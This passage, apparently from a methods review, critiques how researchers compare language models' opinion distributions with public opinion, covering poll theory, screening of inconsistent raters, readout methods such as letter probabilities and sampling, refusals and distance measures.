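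The sociologist Herbert Blumer raised a more basic objection to defining opinion by the method of asking. In a 1948 paper, reprinted in *Symbolic Interactionism* (1969), he criticized the position that "public opinion consists of what public opinion polls poll". He argued that this position leaves open what the results mean, and that people who won't define public opinion independently of polls have no right to present their results as findings about public opinion in the ordinary sense. The same applies to a model. If the target is the set of answers to one wording, a successful test shows that the model reproduces those answers, and claiming that it represents the public's view of free speech requires a further argument.

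Adding "for a given prompt" therefore makes the target definite but narrow. The narrow target is enough for simulating a survey. For a general chatbot, a family average seems more suitable, with each version of the question weighted by how often users phrase it that way. Someone would still have to ask a sample of the public those versions, but a survey of the most common phrasings of an issue is at least feasible.

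### Whether combined answers are public opinion

All four targets assume that researchers can find a population's opinion by adding up individuals, which Blumer denied. He described society as an organization of groups, such as companies, labor unions and farmers' associations, rather than "a mere aggregation of disparate individuals". These groups differ in power and prestige, and they try to influence legislators, officials and other decision-makers, who judge which demands deserve attention. In Blumer's view, public opinion forms and has its effects largely through this process, which a sample of separate individuals leaves out.

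In *Public Opinion Does Not Exist* (1973), the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu rejected three assumptions behind polls: that everyone can have an opinion, that all opinions are equally important, and that people agree on which questions are worth asking. He called the poll percentages in newspapers a "pure and simple artefact" that hides conflicts and differences in power.

Bourdieu's evidence against the first assumption came from people who gave no answer. More women than men failed to answer, and the gap grew as questions became more political. People with more education were more likely to answer questions that required knowledge. Social classes differed little in how often they answered moral questions, such as whether to punish children. Leaving out people who give no answer can therefore change whose opinions a percentage represents. In Bourdieu's example, 20% of people support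 a government, 50% oppose it and 30% don't reply. Without the last group, support rises to 29% and opposition to 71%.

He also argued that people who are asked the same question may answer different ones. A question about relations between teachers and students could be a moral matter to a working-class respondent and a political one to someone from the upper classes. People higher in the social hierarchy gave more liberal answers to some questions about personal freedom and upbringing, but were less favorable to change on questions about strikes and solidarity between workers. Bourdieu concluded that the common claim that the working classes are authoritarian was neither true nor false, because it depended on the kind of question. This is a problem for the formula for P(w), which averages everyone's probability of saying yes as though yes meant the same thing to each person.

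Other scholars thought the real confusion was the idea of a public opinion above individuals. In *Toward a Science of Public Opinion* (1937), Allport complained that writing on the subject was full of analogies, personifications and other figures of speech that hindered clear thinking. Arnold counts Allport among those who see public opinion as the sum of what individuals express. The dispute has lasted. According to *Policing Opinions*, some sociologists hold that public opinion is only an artefact used to legitimise policies, while others hold that it is what polls measure.

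Distributional pluralism is defensible against much of this criticism because it doesn't depend on the term "public opinion". The share of people who would say yes to a question exists whether or not it influences a government, and a model can match it. Individual ambivalence doesn't make that share meaningless either, if readers interpret it as a balance of considerations, as Zaller and Feldman advise. Bourdieu accepted that polls could be useful to social science if researchers treated them rigorously, and he thought the usual complaints about unrepresentative samples had little force.

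One can also reply to Blumer on moral grounds. Counting everyone equally may poorly describe how opinion affects Congress, but it may still be a good rule for an AI system that is supposed to serve everyone. A model that reproduced opinion as Blumer described it would give more weight to organized and powerful groups, which people who want AI systems to reflect human diversity would presumably reject. But this reply makes equal counting a choice about fairness, and a survey can't show that the choice is correct.

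Bourdieu's objection to the choice of questions is harder to answer. When he and his colleagues searched the files of French polling institutes, they found more than 200 questions about education since the protests of May 1968, compared with fewer than 20 from 1960 to 1963. Most of the questions reflected the political concerns of those in power. The institutes often asked whether politics belonged in secondary schools, but very rarely whether schools should change the curriculum or the way they taught. A model could match the French public on all of those questions, and we still wouldn't know whether it matched what parents and students thought about teaching.

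## Which human answers should count

Clayton and colleagues' correction for misreported preferences adjusts a topline but keeps everyone in the sample. A researcher could instead try to identify the answers that express a real opinion and match a model only to those. This changes the target distribution, so the researcher needs good evidence that the discarded answers didn't express real opinions.

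### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues propose this kind of screening for the ratings that companies use to train chatbots. They distinguish four kinds of response.

| Kind of response | Where it comes from | Typical sign | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference but has to answer | Very different ratings of the same item at different times | Exclude it or give it less weight |
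| Constructed preference | The person forms a judgment from whatever stands out | Different ratings when only the wording changes | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The person is confused or careless, or the question is faulty | A rating that makes no sense for the content, or that depends on order | Fix the question or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | The person has a real view, perhaps not a fully settled one | Similar ratings across times, wordings and related items | Train on it and preserve disagreement between people |

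Researchers can check whether a person answers consistently by repeating an item later, rewording it, swapping the order of two responses, or seeing whether the person takes similar positions on related items. None of these checks would reveal that people understand a word differently. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both may give very steady ratings of different qualities.

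The checks also can't cleanly separate the first two kinds. In Zaller and Feldman's model, people who draw on conflicting considerations will answer differently at different times even though they have views. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look identical, and they distinguish the two by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the item.

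### Inconsistent ratings in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing collections of ratings. The first comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). Its 1,500 participants were born in 75 countries, and most of them talked with language models and scored the responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a number from 1 to 100 without displaying it. The second comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 chatbot requests from 0 to 100.

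Ghafouri and colleagues found similar items using embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers so that software can calculate how close two texts are in meaning. They counted a pair of similar items as inconsistent if the same person's scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

The PluriHarms figure is too high because requests can be similar in meaning but differ in harm. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each original request, from harmless to clearly harmful, so two requests may resemble each other because one is a milder version of the other. The 673 comparisons come from only seven pairs of requests, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in four of those pairs one request was worse. For example, one request asked how a school records and shares grades,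 and the other asked what personal details it keeps about its students. In a second analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues counted a person as consistent if that person rated the worse request more than 15 points higher. The 35.7% includes all 106 of these cases as inconsistent.

The three pairs that they judged equivalent are better evidence. The two scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. If a person has a fixed view but places the slider with a normally distributed random error that has a standard deviation of 10 points, two ratings will differ by at least 15 points about 29% of the time, but by more than 30 only about 3% of the time. Slider error could therefore explain many of the smaller gaps but not most of the larger ones.

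Some of the larger gaps may reflect real differences in meaning. One person gave a harm score of 100 to a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request about maximizing its power while suppressing automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues consider these the same request, but people on average rated the first 15 points more harmful, perhaps because maximizing power sounds like a legitimate aim. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and embeddings can't settle whether they are because they don't measure harm.

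### The 44 repeated items

In about half of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, the two chatbot responses were not identical, so people may have had a reason to score them differently. Ghafouri and colleagues excluded these, along with pairs in which the responses came from different models. That left 44 cases in which one person gave different scores to the same response from the same model to the same prompt, with an average gap of 35 points.

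They classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One non-attitude came from a person who typed "Hello" and rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another person gave 87 and 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. They counted this as a constructed preference because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive. In one of the measurement artifacts, a person gave 47 and 1 to a response that only repeated the user's question.

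Many of these ratings probably came from the same moment, although Ghafouri and colleagues describe them as coming from different occasions. After the first turn of a PRISM conversation, people scored two responses that one model had generated to the same prompt, and models sometimes produce the same short reply twice. Someone who sees two identical replies may move only one slider, or assume they have to choose a favorite. Four of the nine PRISM examples printed in the paper include a score of exactly 50, as one would expect if some people left a slider in the middle. Such cases are evidence of carelessness or confusion, but they don't show whether opinions are stable over time.

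The classification also depended heavily on the conversation's topic. All 25 non-attitudes involved facts or pleasantries such as greetings and thanks, and the researchers thought people could hardly have strong preferences about these. Only 4 of the 44 cases concerned ethical or political values, and none counted as a non-attitude. The results therefore give little reason to think people lack preferences about values, which matter most for distributional pluralism. They also can't show how common non-attitudes are, because Ghafouri and colleagues classified only the inconsistent pairs.

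### Removing inconsistent raters

To see how inconsistent people affect the overall results, Ghafouri and colleagues needed another measure, because nobody rated the same request twice in PluriHarms. They grouped the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each person:

inconsistency ratio = variance of ratings within a theme ÷ expected variance in a random set of that person's ratings

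They treat a low ratio as a sign of stable preferences, but a careful rater can have a high one. Suppose someone rates five requests in a theme, ordered from mild to severe, at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Their variance within the theme is much higher than that of someone who rates all five at 80, yet they may be judging each request on its merits while the other person reacts only to the subject. This is a serious problem for PluriHarms because its requests differ in severity by design.

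Keeping only the more consistent half of people, those with below-median ratios, would raise the average harmfulness rating of requests by about 6.6 points. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the shift caused by filtering as 13.2 points, which is the difference between the two halves' averages. The actual shift is half that because the average for everyone already includes the more consistent half.

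They also drew repeated samples of five people and labeled a request harmful if most of the five rated it on the harmful side of 50. They report that filtering reversed the label for 18.6% of requests. According to the paper's appendix, 17 of the 150 labels changed when the samples came only from the more consistent half, and 11 changed when they came only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% seems to combine both counts, but filtering keeps only the more consistent half, so it changed 17 labels, or about 11%.

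Even 11% is hard to interpret without knowing how many labels would change if a random half of the raters were left out. Li and colleagues deliberately took nearly two thirds of their requests from the middle of the harm scale, where a small change in who the raters are can reverse a majority.

Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a model on filtered ratings, and they say whether filtering would improve one is still an open question. Their advice for collecting new data has better support. They suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and estimate that this would add 5% to 10% to the cost. Researchers could then measure consistency directly instead of relying on embeddings or themes.

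### Asking people whether they have an opinion

Surveys can also ask people how often they think about an issue. In October 2010, Cobb and Nance (2011), in *The Consequences of Measuring Non-Attitudes about Foreign Trade Preferences*, asked 663 adults in North Carolina how often they thought about trade. 51% said they rarely or never did, and 17% said they did often or a lot. Trade should have been a familiar subject there, since the state had lost about 380,000 manufacturing jobs after the North American Free Trade Agreement took effect.

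When asked about joining more agreements of this kind, 51% of respondents initially chose "neutral". The rest were almost evenly divided, with slightly more against. Pressing the neutral respondents to take a side produced a majority in favor. But among people who thought about trade often or a lot, opponents outnumbered supporters by about two to one. A model that matched this survey could lean either way, depending on whose answers the researcher counted.

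People who rarely or never thought about trade leaned in favor. If people without an opinion had guessed at random, they would have split evenly and only narrowed the gap between the two sides. Cobb and Nance suggest that cues in the wording can produce such a lean. If so, neither collecting more answers nor applying the correction for random misreporting would remove the bias.

Cobb and Nance also tested whether the people who had thought about trade voted in line with their opinions. In that year's US Senate race, Richard Burr supported free trade and Elaine Marshall opposed it.

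| Position on trade agreements | Planned to vote for Burr, among people who rarely or never thought about trade | Planned to vote for Burr, among everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 34% | 61% |
| Oppose | 80% | 61% |

Cobb and Nance conclude that people who think about trade vote "more correctly". That is true only relative to the others, who tended to favor the candidate they disagreed with. Among people who had thought about trade, Burr had the same support from both sides of the issue, so their opinions on trade did not predict their votes. They may have cared more about other issues. These results are therefore weak evidence that the screening question identified people with firmer opinions.

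Groeneman (2011), in *Some Reflections on "Contemporary Issues with Public Policy Polls"*, suggests deciding issue by issue whether to offer "don't know". A pollster can leave it out when nearly everyone can reasonably be expected to have a view already. This seems sensible for a subject such as abortion, but it depends on the pollster's judgment about what the public has considered.

### The people a filter removes

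Screening out people without opinions can do harm because they are not spread evenly across the population. *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (Krosnick et al., 2002) reports nine experiments in which the least educated people were the most likely to choose "no opinion". People also chose it more often late in a survey and when they were making little effort. Since leaving the option out did not make answers less consistent, Krosnick and colleagues concluded that offering it may prevent researchers from measuring some meaningful opinions.

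*The willingness to state an opinion*, which draws on Bourdieu's work, reports that people with lower incomes are also more likely to answer "don't know" to political questions. According to *Opinion Polls, Information Effects and Political Equality*, polls can overstate how conservative the public is on economic questions because well-informed people tend to be richer and are more likely to state an opinion.

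Suppose half the public is poorer and half is richer, and 70% of the poorer half and 30% of the richer half favor a new benefit. Overall support is 50%. If a filter removes half of the poorer people but only a tenth of the richer ones, support among those who remain will be about 44%. The researcher could restore the 50% by giving the remaining poorer people more weight, but this works only if the people removed from each group would have answered like those who stayed.

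Adam Berinsky calls the loss of these preferences "exclusion bias" in *Silent Voices* (2004). His objection assumes that people who say "don't know" have preferences. Some clearly do, such as a person who opposes racially integrated schools but would rather not admit it to an interviewer. Others may have interests at stake but no opinion. Excluding someone with no view on an obscure trade bill loses no opinion, but the result then describes only people with opinions, and a researcher should not present it as the view of all adults.

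Filters for inattention have similar problems. Jenke and King criticize the common use of trick questions, such as asking what color a red pen writes. Pass rates on six such questions ranged from about 30% to nearly 100%, and people's results on them were not measurably more stable than their answers to ordinary questions. Trick questions may also make people suspicious of the rest of the survey.

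Jenke and King prefer to ask how preoccupied people were with other concerns just before the survey. Only 6.2% of respondents changed their answer to this question by the end of the survey, and the answer predicts instability well. However, about a third of respondents said they were very or fairly preoccupied, and young people were much more preoccupied than old people. Jenke and King accept that removing preoccupied respondents limits a researcher's conclusions to the people who remain. They advise researchers who need results for everyone, such as those predicting an election, to estimate the missing answers or recruit more people from the groups most likely to be preoccupied.

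Filtering out inconsistent respondents can distort the opinion distribution even when it doesn't single out any demographic group. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, income, politics and other traits did little to predict a person's inconsistency ratio, although with 97 people they could have missed small effects. But people with high ratios gave lower harm ratings, so removing them would make the public look stricter than it is. Weighting by age or income would not correct this, because the filter selects people by their inconsistency, which is closely related to the opinion being measured.

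### Replacing answers through deliberation

A deliberative poll measures considered opinion by keeping people who know little about an issue in the sample and giving them a chance to form a view. According to Colorado Politics (2026), the political scientist James Fishkin began developing the method in the late 1980s and conducted the first such poll in Britain in 1994.

One ambitious example is America in One Room, held in 2019. *How Polarized is America . . . Really?*, by Dennis, Fishkin and colleagues, describes a sample of 523 registered voters from 47 states. The voters spent a long weekend discussing immigration, healthcare, the economy and taxes, the environment, and foreign policy with trained, neutral moderators. They answered the same questions before and after, as did a control group of 844 people who did not attend.

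*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports that the participants' views on policy changed a great deal and became less polarized. Participants also came to like the other party more. Positive feelings rose 13 points among Democrats and 14 among Republicans, according to *America in One Room*, a summary by NORC, the research organization that recruited them. Fishkin told Salon that the control group "didn't change appreciably at all on the issues" (*Civil discourse over "civil war"*, 2019), so events in the news probably don't explain the change. Comparing the two groups can't show how much of it came from the information, the arguments or spending a weekend with people from the other party.

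It is also unclear how long the new opinions lasted. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, surveyed both groups again about a year later and found significant differences in the two groups' voting intentions. But PolicyEd (2022), an educational website, says that participants "ultimately went back to their old views". If their policy views did revert, the ordinary poll would have been a better guide to even the participants' views a year later.

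The main objection is that the results don't represent the opinions of American voters as a whole. Hardly any voters attended the weekend, and the rest presumably resembled the control group, whose opinions changed little. The participants' views moved closer together, so a model that matched those views would express less disagreement than there is among voters.

Fishkin presents the method as a pilot for "a more substantive form of public opinion", so he might accept much of this objection. But using the participants' answers as a target requires judging that considered opinions deserve more weight than the ones people hold now, and many voters might reject that judgment. The method would also be expensive to apply widely. America in One Room covered five issues in a weekend, while researchers often test models on hundreds of survey questions.

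## How an opinion distribution is read out of a model

To compare a model with a human target, a researcher needs a readout method, which is a procedure that turns the model's output into a distribution over the answer options. Different methods can give very different distributions for the same model and question, so a score depends on the method as well as the model.

### OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA

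Much of this research relies on two 2023 collections of survey questions. One is OpinionQA, which Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* and built from 15 polls that Pew ran on its American Trends Panel between 2017 and 2021. It has 1,498 multiple-choice questions on subjects from guns to family life. For each question, it gives the weighted distribution of answers among all respondents and within each of 60 demographic groups.

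Because a model sees each question alone, questions that referred to earlier ones were reworded, and those whose wording depended on a previous answer were dropped. The model therefore answers a slightly different survey from Pew's, without seeing the preceding questions, which can shift human answers.

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. The opinions of all 60 demographic groups were closer to those of the American public as a whole than any model's were. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which was trained on human feedback, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer. They present their collection of survey questions as a probe and warn against using it as a benchmark to optimize, since an exact match with public opinion may not be desirable.

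*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to other countries. Its dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,203 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, an academic survey whose latest wave covers 66 countries and regions. That wave has more than 1,000 respondents in each country or region, according to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025).

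Durmus and colleagues tested one model, from Anthropic, and found that its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asking it to answer as someone from a given country moved its answers, but often too far. When the prompt mentioned Russia, its probability of calling sex between unmarried adults "morally unacceptable" rose from 0.8% to 73.9%, while about 31% of Russians gave that answer. Durmus and colleagues caution that the surveys were designed for people and have limited validity for models.

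Later work has mostly reused these questions. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) combines samples from both collections with a new set of questions about taste, in which 346 people said how likely they were to read various books. Researchers have also developed more ways of getting a distribution from a model.

| Readout method | What the researcher treats as the model's opinion |
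|---|---|
| Answer-letter probabilities | The probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and so on as the next token |
| Repeated sampling | The share of runs in which the model gives each answer |
| Stated percentages | The percentages the model writes when asked how people would answer |
| Simulated respondents | The average over many prompts, each describing a different person |
| Classified free text | The position that a reader or a second program finds in a written reply |

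### Probabilities of the answer letters

Santurkar and colleagues ended each prompt where the answer letter should come and recorded the model's probability for each letter as the next token. They then divided by the total for all the letters, so that the shares add up to 100%:

share of A = p(A) ÷ [p(A) + p(B) + p(C) + p(D)]

This method needs only one run per question and has no sampling error, but it ignores every reply that doesn't start with an answer letter. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.18, B 0.09 and C 0.03, and the other 0.70 goes to openings such as "Sure". The method rescales the letters' probabilities to 60%, 30% and 10%. Santurkar and colleagues found that the letters' total probability averaged at least 30% in every model. They considered this reasonable, but it means the distribution may describe a minority of the replies a model would give.

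*Look at the Text* (2024) explains that the method made sense for earlier models, which followed instructions so poorly that their written answers were hard to interpret. Chat models write readable answers, so researchers can check whether the letters predict those answers.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the most probable answer letter with the option chosen in the written reply for six chat models on 414 OpinionQA questions about public issues. They identified the option chosen in the reply with a trained classifier that was 99% accurate. In the Llama 2 family, the letter and the written choice differed in 66.2% of cases for the smallest model and 13.3% for the largest. Refusals caused many of the mismatches but not all.

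The prompt's format also affected the first-token letters more than the written answers. When the prompt included a sample question that ended with "Answer: C", the largest Llama 2 model favored C as its first token about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly. The mismatch was smaller in larger models, so it may be smaller in current models too, but researchers have to read the replies to find out.

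### Repeated sampling

A more direct method is to run the same prompt many times and count the answers. If the model always replies with a single letter, and the software draws tokens according to the model's own probabilities, each letter's share of the answers will match its probability, apart from random variation. The shares and probabilities can differ when the model writes something before its answer, because each word changes the probabilities of the words after it.

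Sampling a model's answers introduces a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points for each answer with 100 runs, and up to about 18 with 30 runs.

The result also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how varied the model's choices are. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1 ÷ T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A 60–40 split stays the same at T = 1, becomes about 69–31 at T = 0.5, and approaches 100–0 as T nears zero. Always taking the most probable token is called greedy decoding.

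*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) lists 25 earlier studies that gave surveys to language models. Ten took only one answer per prompt, three by greedy decoding and seven by sampling once. To see how much this matters, Libovický gave World Values Survey questions to four small models, using both greedy decoding and sampling. The prompts asked for either a score alone or step-by-step reasoning followed by a score. The table shows the mean squared difference between the models' scores and the average American answer, with all scales converted to 0–1.

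| Model | Score only, greedy | Score only, sampled | Step by step, greedy | Step by step, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
| Mistral | 0.094 | 0.041 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| EuroLLM | 0.165 | 0.059 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.199 | 0.062 |

On the same measure, the difference is 0.009 between Americans and Britons and 0.069 between Germans and Iranians. Mistral can therefore look about as close to Americans as some Western countries are to each other, or more than twice as far from Americans as Germans are from Iranians.

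Sampling gave a closer match than greedy decoding in all eight comparisons. Step-by-step reasoning improved the match for three of the four models when Libovický sampled their answers, but made it much worse for EuroLLM. Libovický recommends both practices, but the evidence for sampling is stronger. Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Averages* that asking models to reason made their simulated shopping choices less like people's, and that more structured reasoning instructions worsened the match further.

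Choosing whichever method best matches the human answers makes sense for predicting a survey, but it is circular for testing whether a model shares a population's opinions, because the human answers then partly determine what counts as the model's.

### Stated percentages

A researcher can also ask the model what percentage of a group would choose each answer. Meister and colleagues compared this with letter probabilities and with a third method, in which the model writes 30 answers in one reply, as if 30 people had responded. They measured the total variation distance between each method's results and the real answers of groups such as Democrats or women. For GPT-4, the average distance was 0.55 with letter probabilities, 0.28 with the 30 answers and 0.23 with stated percentages. Giving every option the same probability would have scored 0.36, which is better than letter probabilities but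 worse than the other two methods.

The model's limited knowledge of the groups can't fully explain the poor result for letter probabilities. In another test, Meister and colleagues told the model how biased a coin was and asked it to simulate a flip. The probabilities for heads and tails were still far from the stated bias, although the model could write a suitable sequence of flips or state the right percentages.

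The "knowledge-to-simulation gap" is the difference between how accurately a model describes a distribution and how accurately it produces answers from it. For Anthropic's Opus, the error was 44% larger when it produced 30 answers than when it stated percentages. Some of that gap comes from the small number of answers, since 30 random draws from the true distribution would still have an average distance of 0.115 from it. Half of the prompts also showed the group's real percentages on five similar questions, which may have helped the models most when they had to state percentages.

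*BehaviorBench* (2026) reports the same gap for most general-purpose models on nine tasks from behavioral science. Models built to imitate human behavior tended to do better when sampled. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second when sampled and last when asked to state the distribution.

*Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions* (Pavlovic and Poesio, 2024) also found that sampling did better than stated percentages when GPT-3.5 was asked whether short texts were offensive or abusive. On texts about Brexit, the distance from the human judgments was 0.36 with stated percentages and about 0.12 with ten samples. The human judges had been unanimous on 69% of those texts, and most of sampling's advantage came from unanimous cases. A method that tends to repeat one answer will do better than one that spreads its percentages when people agree, and worse when they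 are divided.

Spread-out percentages can also produce a good score by accident. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) ranked 66 countries and regions by how well their World Values Survey answers matched the percentages stated by OLMo 3.1, an open model. Mongolia came second, although the model was trained on almost no Mongolian text, probably because both Mongolians' answers and the model's percentages were spread almost evenly over the options.

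Liu and colleagues also asked three models to answer as particular national groups. On 37% of questions, the answer with the highest stated percentage was not the one whose letter was most probable. They conclude that stated percentages show what information a model has about a group, while letter probabilities show how it behaves. They propose taking a weighted average of the two distributions. Across six models and three datasets, this raised agreement on the top answer from 71.6% to 95.6%, but it also increased the distance from the human answers from 0.288 to 0.338. The average is calculated afterwards, so users would not receive answers in those proportions unless someone built a system to draw from it.

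A model may also predict survey results very accurately without being distributionally pluralistic, because it gives every user the same estimate, such as that 52% of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI. Meister and colleagues point out that software could draw answers at random from the stated percentages, and the combined system would then be distributionally pluralistic.

### Averages over simulated respondents

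Researchers can also describe one person at a time, collect an answer for each and average the results, instead of asking about a whole population. They must then decide how much the answers of people with the same profile may vary. Suppose half the population are women, of whom 60% say yes, and half are men, of whom 40% say yes. If the profiles mention only sex and the model always gives the most likely answer, every simulated woman will say yes and every simulated man will say no. The overall result will correctly be 50% yes, but the gap between the sexes will be 100 percentage points instead of 20.

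*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight readout methods for simulated respondents, using ten open models and the profiles of real participants in American and German surveys. Across 32 million simulated answers, asking for a set of percentages for each person and averaging them consistently matched the subgroup distributions best. This method avoids the problem in the example, because the answer for a simulated woman can be 60% yes. Letting the model reason first did not consistently help.

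The method in *Demographic Pluralism* adds variety within each group by writing several different perspectives for people with the same age, sex, education or religion, then combines the groups. Giving all groups equal weight unexpectedly worked slightly better than weighting each group by its share of the population. *Demographic Pluralism* partly explains this by showing that the model's errors were greater for larger groups. The population weights were also rough because they assumed that characteristics such as religion and education are unrelated. Whatever the reason, a better match to the country's overall opinions is weak evidence that the simulated groups resemble the real ones.

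### Free-text answers

People rarely ask a chatbot to choose from a list of lettered options. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the format matters, using the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, an online quiz about political views. In one version, GPT-3.5 and a Mistral model had to choose one of four levels of agreement. In the other, they wrote free text, such as a blog post giving an opinion on the statement, and GPT-4 judged whether it agreed or disagreed. GPT-4's judgments matched human readers' judgments on at least 99% of 200 sampled replies.

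On 19 statements, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice version but mostly disagreed in free text. Mistral did the same on 23 statements. Neither model switched in the opposite direction on any statement. This consistent shift suggests a bias in at least one format, perhaps like the tendency of some survey respondents to agree with whatever they hear.

The free-text prompts still told the models to take a clear stance, so they were less open than an ordinary conversation. Because the quiz has no distribution of answers from a representative sample, the experiment also can't show which format is closer to public opinion. It does show that a model that matches public opinion on multiple-choice questions may not match it in free text.

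### Refusals

In OpinionQA, human respondents refuse to answer multiple-choice questions about 1.5% of the time. Santurkar and colleagues found similar rates of about 2% to 4% for the larger OpenAI models trained on human feedback, while Wang and colleagues found that the smallest Llama 2 model refused up to 51.4% of the time. The two studies tested different models and also counted refusals differently. Santurkar and colleagues measured only the probability of the letter for the "Refused" option, while Wang and colleagues also counted written replies in which the model declined to answer.

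Most studies leave refusals out when they compare distributions. Suppose that in 1,000 runs a model supports a policy 300 times, opposes it 100 times and refuses 600 times. Without the refusals, the model is 75% in favor. If the public is 74% in favor and 25% against, with 1% giving no answer, the match looks nearly perfect. If refusals count as an answer, the total variation distance is 0.59. Dropping refusals also makes the estimate less precise, since 30 runs with the same refusal rate leave only about 12 answers.

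Many of the discarded replies still address the question. Röttger and colleagues read 100 replies in which the model hadn't chosen one of the quiz's options. In 95, the model said it couldn't hold or express an opinion, but 63 contained arguments for both sides and 22 for one side. The model declined to give any answer in only 6. A researcher who discards the two-sided replies may be removing the closest equivalent to a survey's middle option, such as "equally concerned and excited" in Pew's question about AI.

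Telling the model that it must choose is no better as a general solution. Röttger and colleagues found that this worked on some models but had almost no effect on GPT-4. Where it works, it shows which side the model takes when told it must choose. That may be enough to simulate a survey whose respondents had to choose, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary user would see either view.

### How to measure the distance

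Once researchers have both distributions, they need a measure of the gap between them. Total variation distance treats any two different answers as equally far apart, which Santurkar and colleagues considered misleading for ordered answers. If everyone in the public answers "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" is surely closer than one that always answers "not at all".

They used the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving all of the probability by one option costs 1. For four ordered options:

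W = |F₁ − G₁| + |F₂ − G₂| + |F₃ − G₃|

F₁ is the share of the public that chose the first option, F₂ the share that chose one of the first two, and F₃ the share that chose one of the first three. G₁, G₂ and G₃ are the corresponding shares for the model. Dividing by 3 puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence comes from information theory and ignores the order of the options. For a public P and a model Q, it is the sum over all answers y of:

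P(y) × log₂[P(y) ÷ Q(y)]

KL divergence is 0 for a perfect match and infinite if the model never gives an answer that some people give. An infinite value can occur by chance, because an answer the model gives 4% of the time will be missing from about 29% of samples of 30 runs. The result also changes if you swap the human and model distributions.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their average, M:

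JS = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

With base-2 logarithms, it runs from 0 to 1. Durmus and colleagues use its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance.

These measures can disagree about which model is better. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) includes an OpinionQA question about how much priority the US government should give to increasing education spending. The table shows the public's answers, rounded, and those of two invented models.

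| Answer | Public | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A top priority | 54% | 34% | 44% |
| Important, but not a top priority | 34% | 54% | 34% |
| A lower priority | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Should not be done | 4% | 4% | 14% |

To match the public's distribution, 20% of Model X's answers would have to move one step, so its Wasserstein distance is 0.20. For Model Y, 10% would have to move three steps, so its distance is 0.30. X is closer to the public by Wasserstein distance, but Y is closer by Kullback–Leibler divergence (0.09, against 0.13 for X) and Jensen–Shannon divergence (0.025, against 0.033 for X).

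Both rankings are valid. Model X gets the most common answer wrong, and model Y more than triples the share of people who oppose the spending. Y's error is worse under the Wasserstein distance because the options are evenly spaced, so "a top priority" is three times as far from "should not be done" as from the next answer. This distance makes no sense for options without an order, such as political parties.

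The choice of measure affects real results too. When Libovický sampled Llama 3's scores instead of using greedy decoding, the mean squared difference from Americans fell from 0.098 to 0.073, but the Kullback–Leibler divergence rose from 1.71 to 2.99. The choice mattered little in *Demographic Pluralism*, which reports the same conclusions with Jensen–Shannon distance, a version of Wasserstein distance, and a mixture that uses one or the other depending on the type of question.

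A distance is also hard to interpret without a baseline. Moon and colleagues used an unpublished Korean experiment from 2010, in which people said whether they would buy instant noodles under 12 promotions, and how many packs. Four models gave only "buy" answers under every promotion. Their average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the human answers was still only 0.025, because about 95% of the people also said they would buy. For the number of packs, the best model had an average Wasserstein distance of 1.47. Ignoring the promotions and predicting the combined human distribution every time would have reduced the distance to 0.64.

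### Training on survey answers

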